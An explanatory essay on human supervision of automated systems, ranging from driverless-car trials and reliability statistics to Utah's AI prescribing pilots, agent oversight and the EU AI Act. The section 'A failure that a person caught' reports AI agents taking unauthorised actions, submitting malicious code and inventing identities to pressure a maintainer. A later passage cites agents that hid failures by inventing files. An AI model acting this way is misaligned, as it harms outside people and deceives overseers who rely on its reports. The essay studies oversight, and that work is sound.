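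Bainbridge also favoured automatic shutdown for slower failures when stopping is simple and cheap. The case for replacing the supervisor is therefore strongest for machines that can reach a safe state by themselves, as a lift does when it stops between floors.

The 2013 essay *Supervising autonomous cars on autopilot* argued that carmakers could not reach full automation in small steps. A car that runs into heavy rain cannot hand over control at once, because the driver needs time to look up and understand the road. Until then, the car has to keep driving in the rain. According to the essay, a car that can do this could probably drive a long way in the rain and would hardly need the driver.

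Some invented figures show why this doesn't follow. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 minutes of heavy rain. The chance of a mistake is 1 in 6,000 during a ten-second handover, but about 6 per cent during an hour's drive. The car is good enough to hand over safely but not to carry on. The essay's argument about surprises was stronger. People occasionally walk or cycle on motorways, and a car whose driver is not watching has to deal with them from its first day on sale.

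Google gave up on supervised cars after a trial with its own employees. *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), by Waymo, the company that Google's self-driving project became, describes the trial first-hand. In autumn 2012, Google lent self-driving Lexus cars to employees from outside the project for the motorway part of their commutes. They promised in writing to pay attention all the time, and knew that a camera would film them. One turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone. Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech* reports that John Krafcik, Waymo's chief executive, later described employees texting, putting on make-up and falling asleep. Google ended the trial after a few weeks because of the sleeping.

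Google considered ways of keeping drivers engaged, but decided to build cars that needed no human intervention. It suspected that making bored people pay attention was about as hard as making a car drive itself, and it also wanted to carry people who cannot drive. Its account doesn't report how many of the volunteers misbehaved, and Google had a commercial reason to prefer cars without drivers. But the volunteers had promised to watch the road and knew they were on camera, so ordinary owners are unlikely to do better.

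Nautilus' *Your Robot Car Should Ignore You*, a book extract by Hod Lipson and Melba Kurman, describes another experiment, in which Virginia Tech researchers had 12 people spend about three hours on a test track in cars that could steer and control their speed. When the cars were steering, 58 per cent of the drivers watched a DVD at some point. Over the whole session, drivers looked away from the road about a third of the time. The researchers had supplied the entertainment and asked the drivers to imagine a long trip, so the experiment shows how readily people give in to distraction rather than how often they do on real roads.

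Lipson and Kurman blame split responsibility. When two people share a vital task, each may assume the other will do it. Lipson and Kurman accept that people and machines can work well together, as surgeons do with robotic arms, but think this requires each to have a clear and constant role. A driver who must take over whenever the software cannot handle a situation has a role that changes without notice.

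A supervisor can also cause an accident that the machine would have avoided. Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) describes a test driver in Mountain View, California, who saw a car moving towards his lane, took control and swerved right. He had not seen a motorcyclist coming up to pass on the right, and the collision injured the rider. Waymo's own simulation indicated that the software, which was tracking both vehicles, would have slowed down and moved slightly within its lane. The driver's mistake is easy to understand, because he had a fraction of a second to act and was looking at the other car.

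### The case for keeping people in control

In April 2018, a month after the Tempe crash, Ashley Nunes, Bryan Reimer and Joseph Coughlin published "People must retain control of autonomous vehicles" in *Nature*. They argued that driverless cars would always need some human intervention, and that regulators should treat them like aircraft, which carry pilots despite being highly automated. They called the deep-learning software in these cars inherently unpredictable, because it learns from examples in ways that even its designers cannot fully follow. Rare events, such as a lorry tipping over in the wind, are particularly hard to train for. They also asked for displays that would show users why a car was behaving as it did.

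Engineers on a safety mailing list were largely unconvinced by the Nature article on driverless cars, although several shared its doubts about the cars. Ladkin (2018), in *Nature article on driverless cars*, pointed out that nobody can predict exactly what most complex software will do, including the software that shuts down nuclear reactors, yet engineers can be highly confident in reactor shutdown systems. The article needed to explain why they could not be equally confident in a car.

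Jackson (2018), in *Nature article on driverless cars*, quotes a message from Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety. The *Nature* article had complained that no law specifies how much training a car's software needs. Ladkin thought the problem was deeper, because engineers did not know how much would be enough either. The usual standard for safety-related software requires almost sixty documents, and he thought most of them would be impossible to write, or useless, for software of this kind. Aerospace researchers had been trying to assess such software for two decades with little progress.

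That is a serious objection to removing the supervisor, but it does not show that a supervisor would help. Ladkin noted that the article recommended human supervisory control without addressing any of the known problems with such control. Its comparison with aircraft was also poor, because makers of commercial aircraft avoid deep learning. He pointed out that a supporter of driverless cars could reply that keeping people in control leads to a worse result than full automation. Ladkin did not endorse this reply, but he thought the article was open to it.

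Jackson added that emergencies develop much faster in cars than in aircraft, and that watching several cars remotely would be even harder than watching one from inside. The proposed displays would not help much. The engineer Tom Ferrell objected, in a message that Jackson answers, that a car combines its sensor readings far too quickly for a person to follow, and that anyone trying to read the results would not be looking at the road. If the software is as unpredictable as the article claimed, its supervisor cannot predict it either.

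Bishop (2018), in *Nature article on driverless cars*, suggested reversing the roles. People would always drive, and the automation would warn them, or brake if they ignored the warning. The machine, which doesn't get bored, would do the watching. Nobody would have to prove that the machine can drive, because the person would remain responsible for everything the automation misses. But drivers may come to rely on the automatic brakes, and people who cannot drive would gain nothing.

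As a cyclist, Ladkin saw the appeal of Bishop's idea. Cars had hit him three times at low speed in Bielefeld, and speeding drivers had nearly killed him twice. He thought software that merely kept cars to the speed limit would have prevented both near misses. But he also valued transport for people who are too old, too young or too drunk to drive, which only a driverless car can provide.

### How much testing it takes

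Ladkin's question about how to assess the machine has a partial answer in statistics. Suppose a machine fails with probability *p* each time it is used, and that the uses are independent. The probability that it gets through *n* uses without failing is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is large, a long run of successes would be a remarkable piece of luck. Statisticians usually rule out any value of *p* that would give such a run less than a 5 per cent chance. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies

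(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

This is the rule of three. A machine that has worked 300 times without failing may still fail up to 1 time in 100, at 95 per cent confidence. The rule also gives the amount of testing that a claim requires:

| Claim about the machine | Testing needed without a failure |
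|---|---|
| Fails less than 1 time in 1,000 | 3,000 uses |
| Injures people less often than human drivers do (77 per 100 million miles) | 3.9 million miles |
| Kills people less often than human drivers do (1.09 per 100 million miles) | 275 million miles |
| Fails less than once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours |

The two rates for human drivers come from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and that distance is enough only if the cars kill nobody. Measuring a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20 per cent would require observing about 96 deaths. The same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take some 400 years. Injuries are common enough for a company to test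 the claim in a few million miles.

Other estimates for cars also run into billions of miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) compares RAND's figures with those of Mobileye and Volvo, and objects that all three used a statistical distribution that is inaccurate when crashes are few. A better method would change the estimates, but it could not extract much information about deaths from a period in which hardly any occur.

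Aircraft software has to meet much higher standards. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. On average, a single copy would run for more than a million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running together would take 114 years to produce their first failure. They concluded that testing could not establish such reliability.

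Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. They asked what someone who knows nothing else about a program should believe after watching it run for *t*₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this is one half. A program that has run perfectly for 1,000 hours therefore has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. An engineer can reasonably expect better odds only with other evidence, such as a simple design or a good record with similar products.

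Such evidence helps less than engineers might hope. If a development method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, Littlewood and Strigini's formula puts the chance that the next will succeed at 11 in 12. A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but the specification may describe the world wrongly. Littlewood and Strigini thought very reliable software was possible. Some telephone exchanges had kept their downtime within three minutes a year, but people knew this only because the exchanges had been in service for so long.

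Computers have become much faster since then, so companies can simulate far more testing. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and judged that its basic message still held. With enough simulated tests, the main doubt becomes whether the simulator is accurate. They also denied having set a fixed limit on the reliability engineers can demonstrate, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Sociologists of technology have similarly doubted official reliability calculations. Downer (2016) thinks those doubts are justified for nuclear reactors, although aviation's record suggests that such calculations can be accurate.

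Cars pose a further difficulty because their software keeps changing. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that each update may invalidate the experience gathered before it, and that updates may come as often as every week. A company that drove 275 million miles with fifty versions of its software has driven an average of 5.5 million miles with each. Most updates change little, so much of the earlier evidence probably still applies, but the company has to give a reason for thinking so.

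### Doubt about the claim itself

Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, uses an invented example to show how much a small doubt matters. Suppose 90 per cent of newly certified types of airliner crash no more than once in 10 million flights, but 10 per cent are much worse than their makers believe and crash once in 100. A passenger who boards a new type, knowing nothing else about it, accepts a risk of up to

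0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001,

or 1 in 1,000. Almost all of it comes from the chance that the safety analysis was wrong.

Improving the good types would hardly change this figure, but two things could reduce it. One is a second line of defence that works even if the main claim is false. If engineers could show that the bad types crash no more than once in 10,000 flights, the overall risk would fall to about 1 in 100,000. The other is experience, although someone has to be on board for the flights that provide it. A type that crashes once in 100 flights has less than a 1 per cent chance of completing 500 without a crash. After 500 safe flights, the chance that the new type is one of the bad ones is below 1 in 1,000.

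A supervisor might be that second line of defence. One who caught half of the bad types' failures would reduce the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, a useful reduction but far smaller than the hundredfold one in the example. A simple automatic safeguard may do better. For example, a separate device that brakes whenever something solid is close ahead does not have to understand traffic.

Two safeguards are also easier to test than one very good machine. Showing directly that a machine fails less than 1 time in 100,000 takes 300,000 uses without a failure. Showing that it fails less than 1 time in 1,000 takes 3,000, and showing that a backup fails less than 1 time in 100 takes another 300. If the two fail independently, these 3,300 tests support nearly as strong a conclusion as the 300,000. But independence is hard to show, and Butler and Finelli found that no experiment could establish it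 for separately written programs at the level of reliability that aircraft need.

Because reliability is hard to prove, a company often cannot show that its machine is safe enough to run alone. A company that keeps a supervisor has the same difficulty, because it has to show that the machine and the supervisor together are safe enough, and the supervisor's record on rare failures is just as short.

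How reliable a machine has to be also depends on what it replaces. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of robotic surgery, since surgery by humans is known to go wrong quite often. A moderately reliable robot could reduce the risk, and a hospital could confirm this in a reasonable time. Airliners already crash so rarely that their software has to meet a standard of reliability that no test can confirm.

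### An AI that prescribes in Utah

Utah is trying to gather the evidence gradually. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the state allowed Nolla Health's AI to write first prescriptions for acne. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews those for the next 400 after they are issued. From then on, the doctor checks only a weekly sample.

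An earlier pilot in the state covers more serious conditions. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes an AI from the company Doctronic that renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Doctors check its output in real time for the first 250 patients and after the fact for the next 1,000.

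The rule of three shows what each stage can establish if the doctors find no serious errors:

| Stage completed | Patients reviewed so far | Serious errors could still affect up to |
|---|---|---|
| Nolla, approval in advance | 100 | 3% of patients |
| Nolla, review afterwards | 500 | 0.6% |
| Doctronic, checks in real time | 250 | 1.2% |
| Doctronic, review afterwards | 1,250 | 0.24% |

If Nolla's AI treated 100,000 people, an error rate of 0.6 per cent would affect 600 of them. That rate may be acceptable for a skin cream but would be alarming for a drug that can kill. Even Doctronic's lower figure does not rule out one serious error in about 400 patients. Whether that is worse than existing care depends on how often doctors make such errors. If they make one for every 1,000 patients, the AI would have to treat 3,000 patients without a serious error to show that it was no worse.

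These bounds also assume that the reviewing doctors notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the true rate could be twice the bound, or 1.2 per cent after Nolla's first 500 patients. A doctor who has just approved ninety sensible prescriptions may check the next one less carefully. Reviewers can also miss harm that appears weeks later, or that depends on something the patient never mentioned. Finding one error among the 500 would raise the bound from 0.6 to about 0.95 per cent.

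Doctors have criticised the Doctronic pilot. Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board sent a letter of concern, to which the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) replies. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, calls the state's approach a flawed regulatory playbook, while Stanford Health Policy's account says the pilot has meaningful safeguards. In principle, loosening supervision in stages is a sensible response to Strigini's problem, because experience reduces doubt about a new system while only a few people are exposed to it. Utah's stages are short for the strength of the conclusion they have to support, particularly for Doctronic's drugs.

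### Designers, maintainers and remote assistants

Removing the supervisor does not remove human error. Bainbridge observed that designers who regard operators as unreliable also make mistakes, which can be a major source of trouble in running a plant. Boeing's engineers, for example, designed a system that let one faulty sensor push an aircraft's nose down. A design error can endanger more people than one careless driver can, because it is present in every copy of the software.

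Moving human judgement from supervisors to designers gives it better conditions. Designers can take weeks over a decision, test it and ask colleagues to check it, and their corrections reach every copy of the machine. But the work is still slow. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini present, the expected time between a program's failures grew less than fourfold while the total time spent testing it grew nearly twelvefold. Testers find the common faults first, and the rarer ones take longer to appear.

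Bainbridge also pointed out that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves a person the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. Waymo's cars carry passengers without a driver, but a car can request more information from a person in a control centre when it cannot interpret a situation. Other people clean the sensors, repair the brakes and update the maps. Mistakes in maintenance can disable a safeguard as thoroughly as inattention can, as happened at Three Mile Island, where a valve had been left closed.

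Remote assistance is a different job from supervision. Suppose each car requests help once every two hours and an answer takes one minute. An assistant who spends half the time answering could serve 60 cars. The same person could not watch 60 cars for errors the software had missed, which is the job Jackson considered impossible. The arrangement is safe only if the cars can detect when they need help and can wait for an answer. A company that blamed its remote assistants for failures the cars never reported would again be holding people responsible for supervision they could not do.

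### What the supervisor was preventing

Accident records can make a supervisor look useless because they leave out the accidents the supervisor prevented. A pharmacist who phones a doctor about an odd dose may prevent a death, and the only trace is a corrected prescription. If the hospital then judges its prescribing software by the number of patients harmed, it credits the software with the pharmacist's work.

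Kalra and Paddock report that Google's self-driving test cars drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015 and were involved in 11 crashes. According to Fortune (2016), human drivers had also prevented the cars from causing an accident 13 times. The periods may not match exactly, but adding the prevented accidents would more than double the total. Google knew about the prevented accidents because it studied each takeover afterwards to work out what the car would have done, and most employers keep no such record.

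The same method can also reveal takeovers that did harm, like the one that injured the motorcyclist. To decide whether its supervisors are worth keeping, a company needs to know how many takeovers prevented harm and how many caused it. It also has to guess how other people on the road would have reacted if the supervisor had not taken over, and a company that wants to remove its supervisors has an interest in assuming they would have reacted well.

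Driverless cars avoid part of this problem. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities, and reported 85 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death. Unlike Tesla's figures, these do not include the work of an attentive driver. They are the strongest evidence for the last premise, although Waymo produced them itself. They are much weaker evidence about deaths alone, because 56.7 million miles is about a fifth of the distance the rule of three requires.

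The choice of comparison still matters. Early studies of self-driving cars disagreed widely. One, which Kalra and Paddock cite, found that Google's cars might have fewer crashes that damage only property, but could not determine whether the same was true of injuries or deaths. Another, by researchers at the University of Michigan, found self-driving cars nearly five times as likely to be in a crash, according to Fortune. Koopman warns that companies have an incentive to pick a flattering baseline, such as comparing their cars on easy roads with human drivers on all roads. He also thinks a good average is not enough if the cars drive negligently in some situations or shift risk from one group of people to another.

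A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments that compared a person and an AI making decisions together with each working alone. On average, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. The pair tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This contradicts Sheridan's view that people and machines together do better than either alone, at least as a general rule, and it fits the earlier example of a doctor who lowers a program's accuracy by overruling it.

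The finding supports leaving ordinary decisions to a machine that is clearly better at them. It is weaker evidence against keeping a human supervisor to prevent disasters, because most of these experiments measured average accuracy over many cases. A supervisor who makes a hundred small decisions slightly worse but prevents one explosion would be worth employing despite scoring badly in such an experiment.

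### Who answers when there is no supervisor

Traffic law has long assumed that every vehicle has a driver. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times. A car at Level 3 or below still has a driver to whom that rule applies, but a car at Level 4 or 5 may have no driver, so the law has to give the driver's duties to someone else.

Britain has chosen to hold companies legally responsible when a car drives itself. *Asleep at the wheel* (English, 2022) describes proposals by the Law Commission, which recommends changes to the law. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat would be a "user-in-charge" with wide immunity from driving offences, and legal responsibility would fall on the car's makers and suppliers. The user would not be allowed to sleep or use a mobile phone, because the car might prompt them to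 take over. In cars that never need a person to take over, everyone on board would be a passenger. Parliament enacted the immunity in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024.

This removes the main unfairness of the supervisor's position. A manufacturer that tells customers they need not watch the road cannot blame them for not watching it. The manufacturer also has the power to make the car safer. Utah's pilot with Nolla has a similar effect by different means. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain state rules for twelve months, but users whom the AI physically harms can still sue the company under any law that the agreement does not waive. The state also declares that it does not endorse the technology.

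The weak point of the British scheme is the moment when the car hands control back. Under the Act, the user becomes responsible again once the time allowed for taking over has run out. English reports that some carmakers consider ten seconds enough, while Volvo has reportedly said that a driver may need up to two minutes to take control fully. At 70 mph, a car covers about 310 metres in ten seconds and 3.8 kilometres in two minutes. English also fears that companies liable while the car drives itself will hand control back as early as they can. A user who has been reading for an hour could then become legally responsible for avoiding a skidding lorry they have only just seen. Requiring the car to stop safely if nobody takes over would reduce the danger, but it would not protect a user who takes the wheel too late to prevent a crash and is then blamed for it.

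## What would make supervision real

Few of the machines described so far can operate entirely without people. Those who reject the argument's conclusion say that manufacturers and employers should therefore make supervision possible rather than abandon it. Whether they can do so depends on what a supervisor needs.

### Five conditions

A person can supervise a machine only under five conditions:

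1. The failure develops slowly enough for the supervisor to detect it, diagnose it, decide and act.
2. The supervisor has information about the task that does not come from the machine. The loan officer had none.
3. The supervisor has practised the skills needed to judge the machine's work and to take over from it.
4. The supervisor has the authority to stop the machine, and can use it without being punished for a reasonable false alarm.
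5. Failures are frequent enough for the supervisor to expect them, or visible enough to attract attention when they come.

A supervisor needs all five conditions, so improving four of them achieves nothing if the fifth never holds. Small shortfalls also compound. If each condition holds in 90 per cent of cases, independently of the others, all five hold together in only 59 per cent (0.9⁵). Making one of them hold in every case raises the figure to 66 per cent.

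*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises a similar list by Sarah Sterz and others, in which an effective supervisor needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise risks, control over their own conduct (not being drunk or exhausted, for example) and the intention to do the job properly. The five conditions above do not include intention, so they make supervision possible but do not guarantee that anyone will do it.

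### A failure that a person caught

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of several AI models. It gave the agents internet access and switched off some of their safety filters to find the limits of what they could do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports that in 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project, where outsiders can propose changes to the software. It also invented identities to pressure a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes to accept, but the maintainer refused the code.

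The maintainer's position met the five conditions unusually well. A proposed change has no effect until someone accepts it, so there was no deadline. The maintainer could read the code instead of trusting the agent's description of it, and maintainers have practice reading code. The maintainer could also reject the change without anyone else's permission. Finally, maintainers routinely turn down flawed contributions, so they have reason to expect them.

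The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, but the institute's own staff discovered it only on 28 July, when general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. Nobody had set up monitoring to watch this test as it ran. Once the staff knew, they shut down every run within about an hour.

One success does not show how often reviewers catch such code. AISI considers the margin narrow in several of the cases because the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

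### Four supervisors

The conditions give different results for four of the supervisors in this debate:

| | Time | Independent information | Practised skill | Authority | Noticeable failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot in cruise | Usually minutes | Instruments, colleagues, the view outside | Regular training, but little flying by hand | Full | Some hidden by the autopilot |
| Hands-free driver | Often seconds | The view of the road | Ordinary driving, no training as a supervisor | Full | Rare, often without warning |
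| Clinician reading an AI's report | Depends on workload | The scan and the patient | Good, but may fade | Full, though overruling carries legal risk | Rare, and look like correct reports |
| Person approving an AI agent's actions | The agent waits, but requests pile up | Often just the agent's own account | Varies | Full | Rare, and look like harmless requests |

Pilots' supervision of the autopilot is real, because an aircraft at 35,000 feet is usually high enough to give the crew time to work out what is wrong, and pilots train for failures they may never meet. Its main weakness is that an autopilot can mask a growing problem until little time remains.

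A driver using a hands-free system can realistically catch some failures but not others. An attentive driver had time to act in San Antonio, but may not have enough when a car fails to brake for a red light. A camera that makes drivers look up doesn't lengthen that time. Carmakers can reasonably ask drivers to handle slow failures, but should design the car as if nobody would catch the fast ones.

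Whether a clinician's supervision is real depends on how the hospital organises the work. A clinician who examines the scan before opening the AI's report has their own judgement to compare with the software's. One who reads only the report can catch an error that contradicts the patient's history, but not a tumour that the software missed. Examining the scan first takes at least as long as working without the software, so the hospital gains accuracy but saves no time.

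As companies usually arrange it, the role of the person approving an agent's actions is largely fictional. The agent waits for permission, so its speed isn't a problem, but the approver often relies on the agent's own description of what it will do. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers trusted an agent to follow its stated plan and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. The role could be real for a few important requests if the approver saw direct evidence, such as a list of the files a command would delete.

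The open-source maintainer also had to decide whether to approve an agent's work, and did it well. One difference is that the maintainer had not asked for the code and lost nothing by refusing it. A developer who has asked an agent to finish a feature by Friday wants to approve the work so that the feature is done on time.

### Machines that show what they are doing

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) argued in *The "Problem" of Automation* that poor feedback was at fault in accidents people blamed on too much automation. In 1985, for example, a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine. The autopilot compensated, without alerting the crew, until it no longer could. The crew then had no time to find the cause, and the aircraft fell 31,500 feet before they regained control.

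Another, luckier crew had just reached 35,000 feet when the second officer noticed that one fuel tank was emptying although the engines were drawing on a different one. While he went to look at the wing, the captain saw that the control wheel had turned to the right. Fuel was pouring from the wing, and the autopilot had been correcting for the lost weight. All three crew members could have seen the wheel turning, but nobody noticed until the second officer mentioned the fuel.

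Norman imagined the captain handing the controls to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The first officer would probably have remarked that the aircraft kept needing more correction. An autopilot can fly well without alerting the crew to this, so its designers may consider their work finished before they have thought about the crew.

The same idea would give Bainbridge's operator more time to deal with the leaking tank. If the inlet valve is normally 40 per cent open, and a growing leak makes the controller open it by another percentage point every minute, the level begins to fall only after an hour, when the valve can open no further. An alert set to sound when the valve was ten points above its usual position would inform the operator after ten minutes, leaving fifty to act before the level began to fall.

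The alert would also sound whenever the plant needed more water for an ordinary reason, and frequent alerts make a control room hard to work in. Norman wanted something closer to conversation between colleagues, but admitted that nobody knew how to build it. A programmer could write a check for a fuel leak or a failing engine, but not for a problem nobody had foreseen.

Norman's own evidence suggests that even human conversation is an unreliable safeguard. In a United Airlines simulator study, captains pretended to be incapacitated while landing, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground. The other crew members took between 30 seconds and four minutes to realise what was wrong and correct it. When Norman took part in an informal simulator re-enactment of the fuel leak, the second officer again missed the turned wheel, although he had read the report of the original incident.

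AI models can now describe an unexpected pattern in words, which makes Norman's goal more practical than it was in 1989. But a machine's description of its own behavior is not independent evidence of what it did. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures by inventing files or substituting other sources for ones they could not find.

Bainbridge had a simpler rule, that automatic systems should fail obviously. An agent that cannot open a document should stop and say so, instead of writing a plausible summary. She also proposed that machines work at a pace people can follow. Together, these measures would let a supervisor see a failure and have time to respond, but the machine would work more slowly and stop more often.

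### Measures for people who supervise agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi think that better displays are necessary but insufficient, because using AI agents weakens the abilities people need to check them. They summarise this as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their remedies fall into six groups:

| Group | Example | What it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The supervisor records a decision before seeing the agent's | Independent judgement |
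| Decision design | The agent completes a unit of work and presents all its changes together | Time |
| Behavioural monitoring | The employer plants known errors and counts how many the supervisor catches | Noticeable failures |
| Training and exercises | The supervisor regularly does the task without AI | Skill |
| Workload and scheduling | The employer enforces breaks and rotates staff | Alertness |
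| Role design | The supervisor gains nothing from approving the work | Motivation |

Planted errors are an especially direct way to deal with rare failures. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the employer adds 20 harmless imitations of harmful requests. The supervisor now sees 21 suspicious requests among 1,020. By the earlier formula, a supervisor trying to minimize mistakes would need evidence 999 times more likely to come from a harmful request than from an ordinary one before the imitations were added, and only about 48 times more likely afterward.

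The employer also learns how well supervision is working, which it cannot learn from approval rates alone. If the supervisor misses 8 of the 20 planted errors, the estimated miss rate is 40 per cent, though with so few tests the true figure could easily be anywhere from 20 to 60. The estimate is useful only if the planted errors resemble real ones, because a supervisor who learns to recognise the planted ones may score well and still approve a request with a real error.

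Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge people's performance instead of supporting them. A measure also tends to become less informative once people try to score well on it. For example, if a company tracks how long reviewers spend on each request, reviewers can leave the window open while doing something else.

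The researchers also describe how poor supervision could make agents worse. Developers often train AI models on people's reactions to their output. If tired supervisors readily approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, and developers count those approvals as successes, training will reward such summaries. The next supervisor will then find errors harder to spot. The researchers present this loop as a possibility and have not measured it.

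Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions, often while a long plan is already under way. The comparison is weak, but so is some of their evidence for lasting harm. They cite signs of reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with AI, which is far from showing that supervisors lose the ability to catch errors. Several of their proposed remedies are also new and still need testing.

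Supervisors' views of the work also matter. Faas and colleagues held workshops with four groups of three people from psychology and computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistake the AI was likely to make, or to concentrate on borderline marks.

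### From single decisions to limits, samples and audits

Much recent advice on AI agents moves people away from approving individual actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that nobody can approve every step of a long task. It recommends that people make decisions at set points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, and review other work in batches. People can give more freedom to agents that prove reliable, much as Utah loosens its checks on AI prescriptions.

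Some developers already work partly in this way. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found four kinds of supervision among people who use software agents: setting limits before handing over a task, planning the work with the agent, watching it in progress and reviewing the result. The first two happen before the agent can make a mistake, when a person has as much time as they want.

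*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general framework. It defines oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so an employer cannot satisfy the definition just by appointing someone. The supervisor needs relevant information, and has to notice it and interpret it correctly. They also have to be capable of intervening, and the intervention has to be feasible in the circumstances.

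The framework divides supervision into three layers. Take a hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding in brain scans. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects individual reports. In the systemic layer, other staff look for patterns across many patients and can have the software retrained. In the compliance layer, an officer enforces legal and contractual duties. One person can work in more than one layer. A radiologist who keeps seeing the same mistake can also report it to someone able to fix the cause.

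The systemic layer can detect problems that no individual could. Suppose a program normally misses 2 per cent of bleeds, but misses 5 per cent after the hospitals using it buy new scanners. A radiologist who sees 60 bleeds in six months would expect about one miss before and three after, a difference that could easily be chance. Someone with records of 600 bleeds would expect 12 misses before and 30 after, which is hard to overlook. The records have to include bleeds that the software missed and doctors found later. Finding the problem this way doesn't help the patients it has already affected.

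Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, it showed that two official supervisors might each leave a problem to the other. The template can expose a badly designed role, but they have not tested whether using it reduces harm. They also accept that real-time oversight may not be feasible for systems made up of many agents, which may need built-in limits instead.

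Having people set limits and audit actions addresses the shortage of time, and it fits the idea that meaningful human control need not mean controlling each action. But audits happen after the agent has acted. If it has sent a confidential file to a stranger, an auditor may find the mistake the next morning and be unable to undo it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work for agents, and that some actions may be impossible to reverse. Audits therefore suit work that people can correct later, while irreversible actions need a limit or a decision beforehand.

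### What European law requires

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the AI Act's rules on human oversight, requires companies that make high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, supervisors must be able to understand the system, monitor it for faults, interpret its output, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, decide not to use it in a particular case, override it, and stop it.

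When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration and border control.

Article 14 covers authority well and information fairly well. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article sets a minimum time for a decision or requires practice at working without the system. Awareness of automation bias is also weak protection. In Victor's test-track study, drivers who had heard about their car's limits still hit the obstacle.

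Companies do not have to comply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which became law in July, postponed the requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as software for selecting job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. Systems already on the market are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private clinic could therefore keep using an older diagnostic program indefinitely without Article 14 applying to it.

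When the rules do apply, regulators will have to find out whether supervisors can do what the law requires. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily show this. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but needs a different kind of test to find out whether a supervisor would recognise when to press it.

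Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people cannot do what the policies expect of them. The policies then give agencies "a false sense of security" about adopting faulty or controversial algorithms, and help agencies and suppliers avoid accountability for the harm these algorithms cause.

The danger arises when an agency or the public accepts an algorithm only because they were promised a supervisor, just as an operator's presence is used to justify a cheaper machine.

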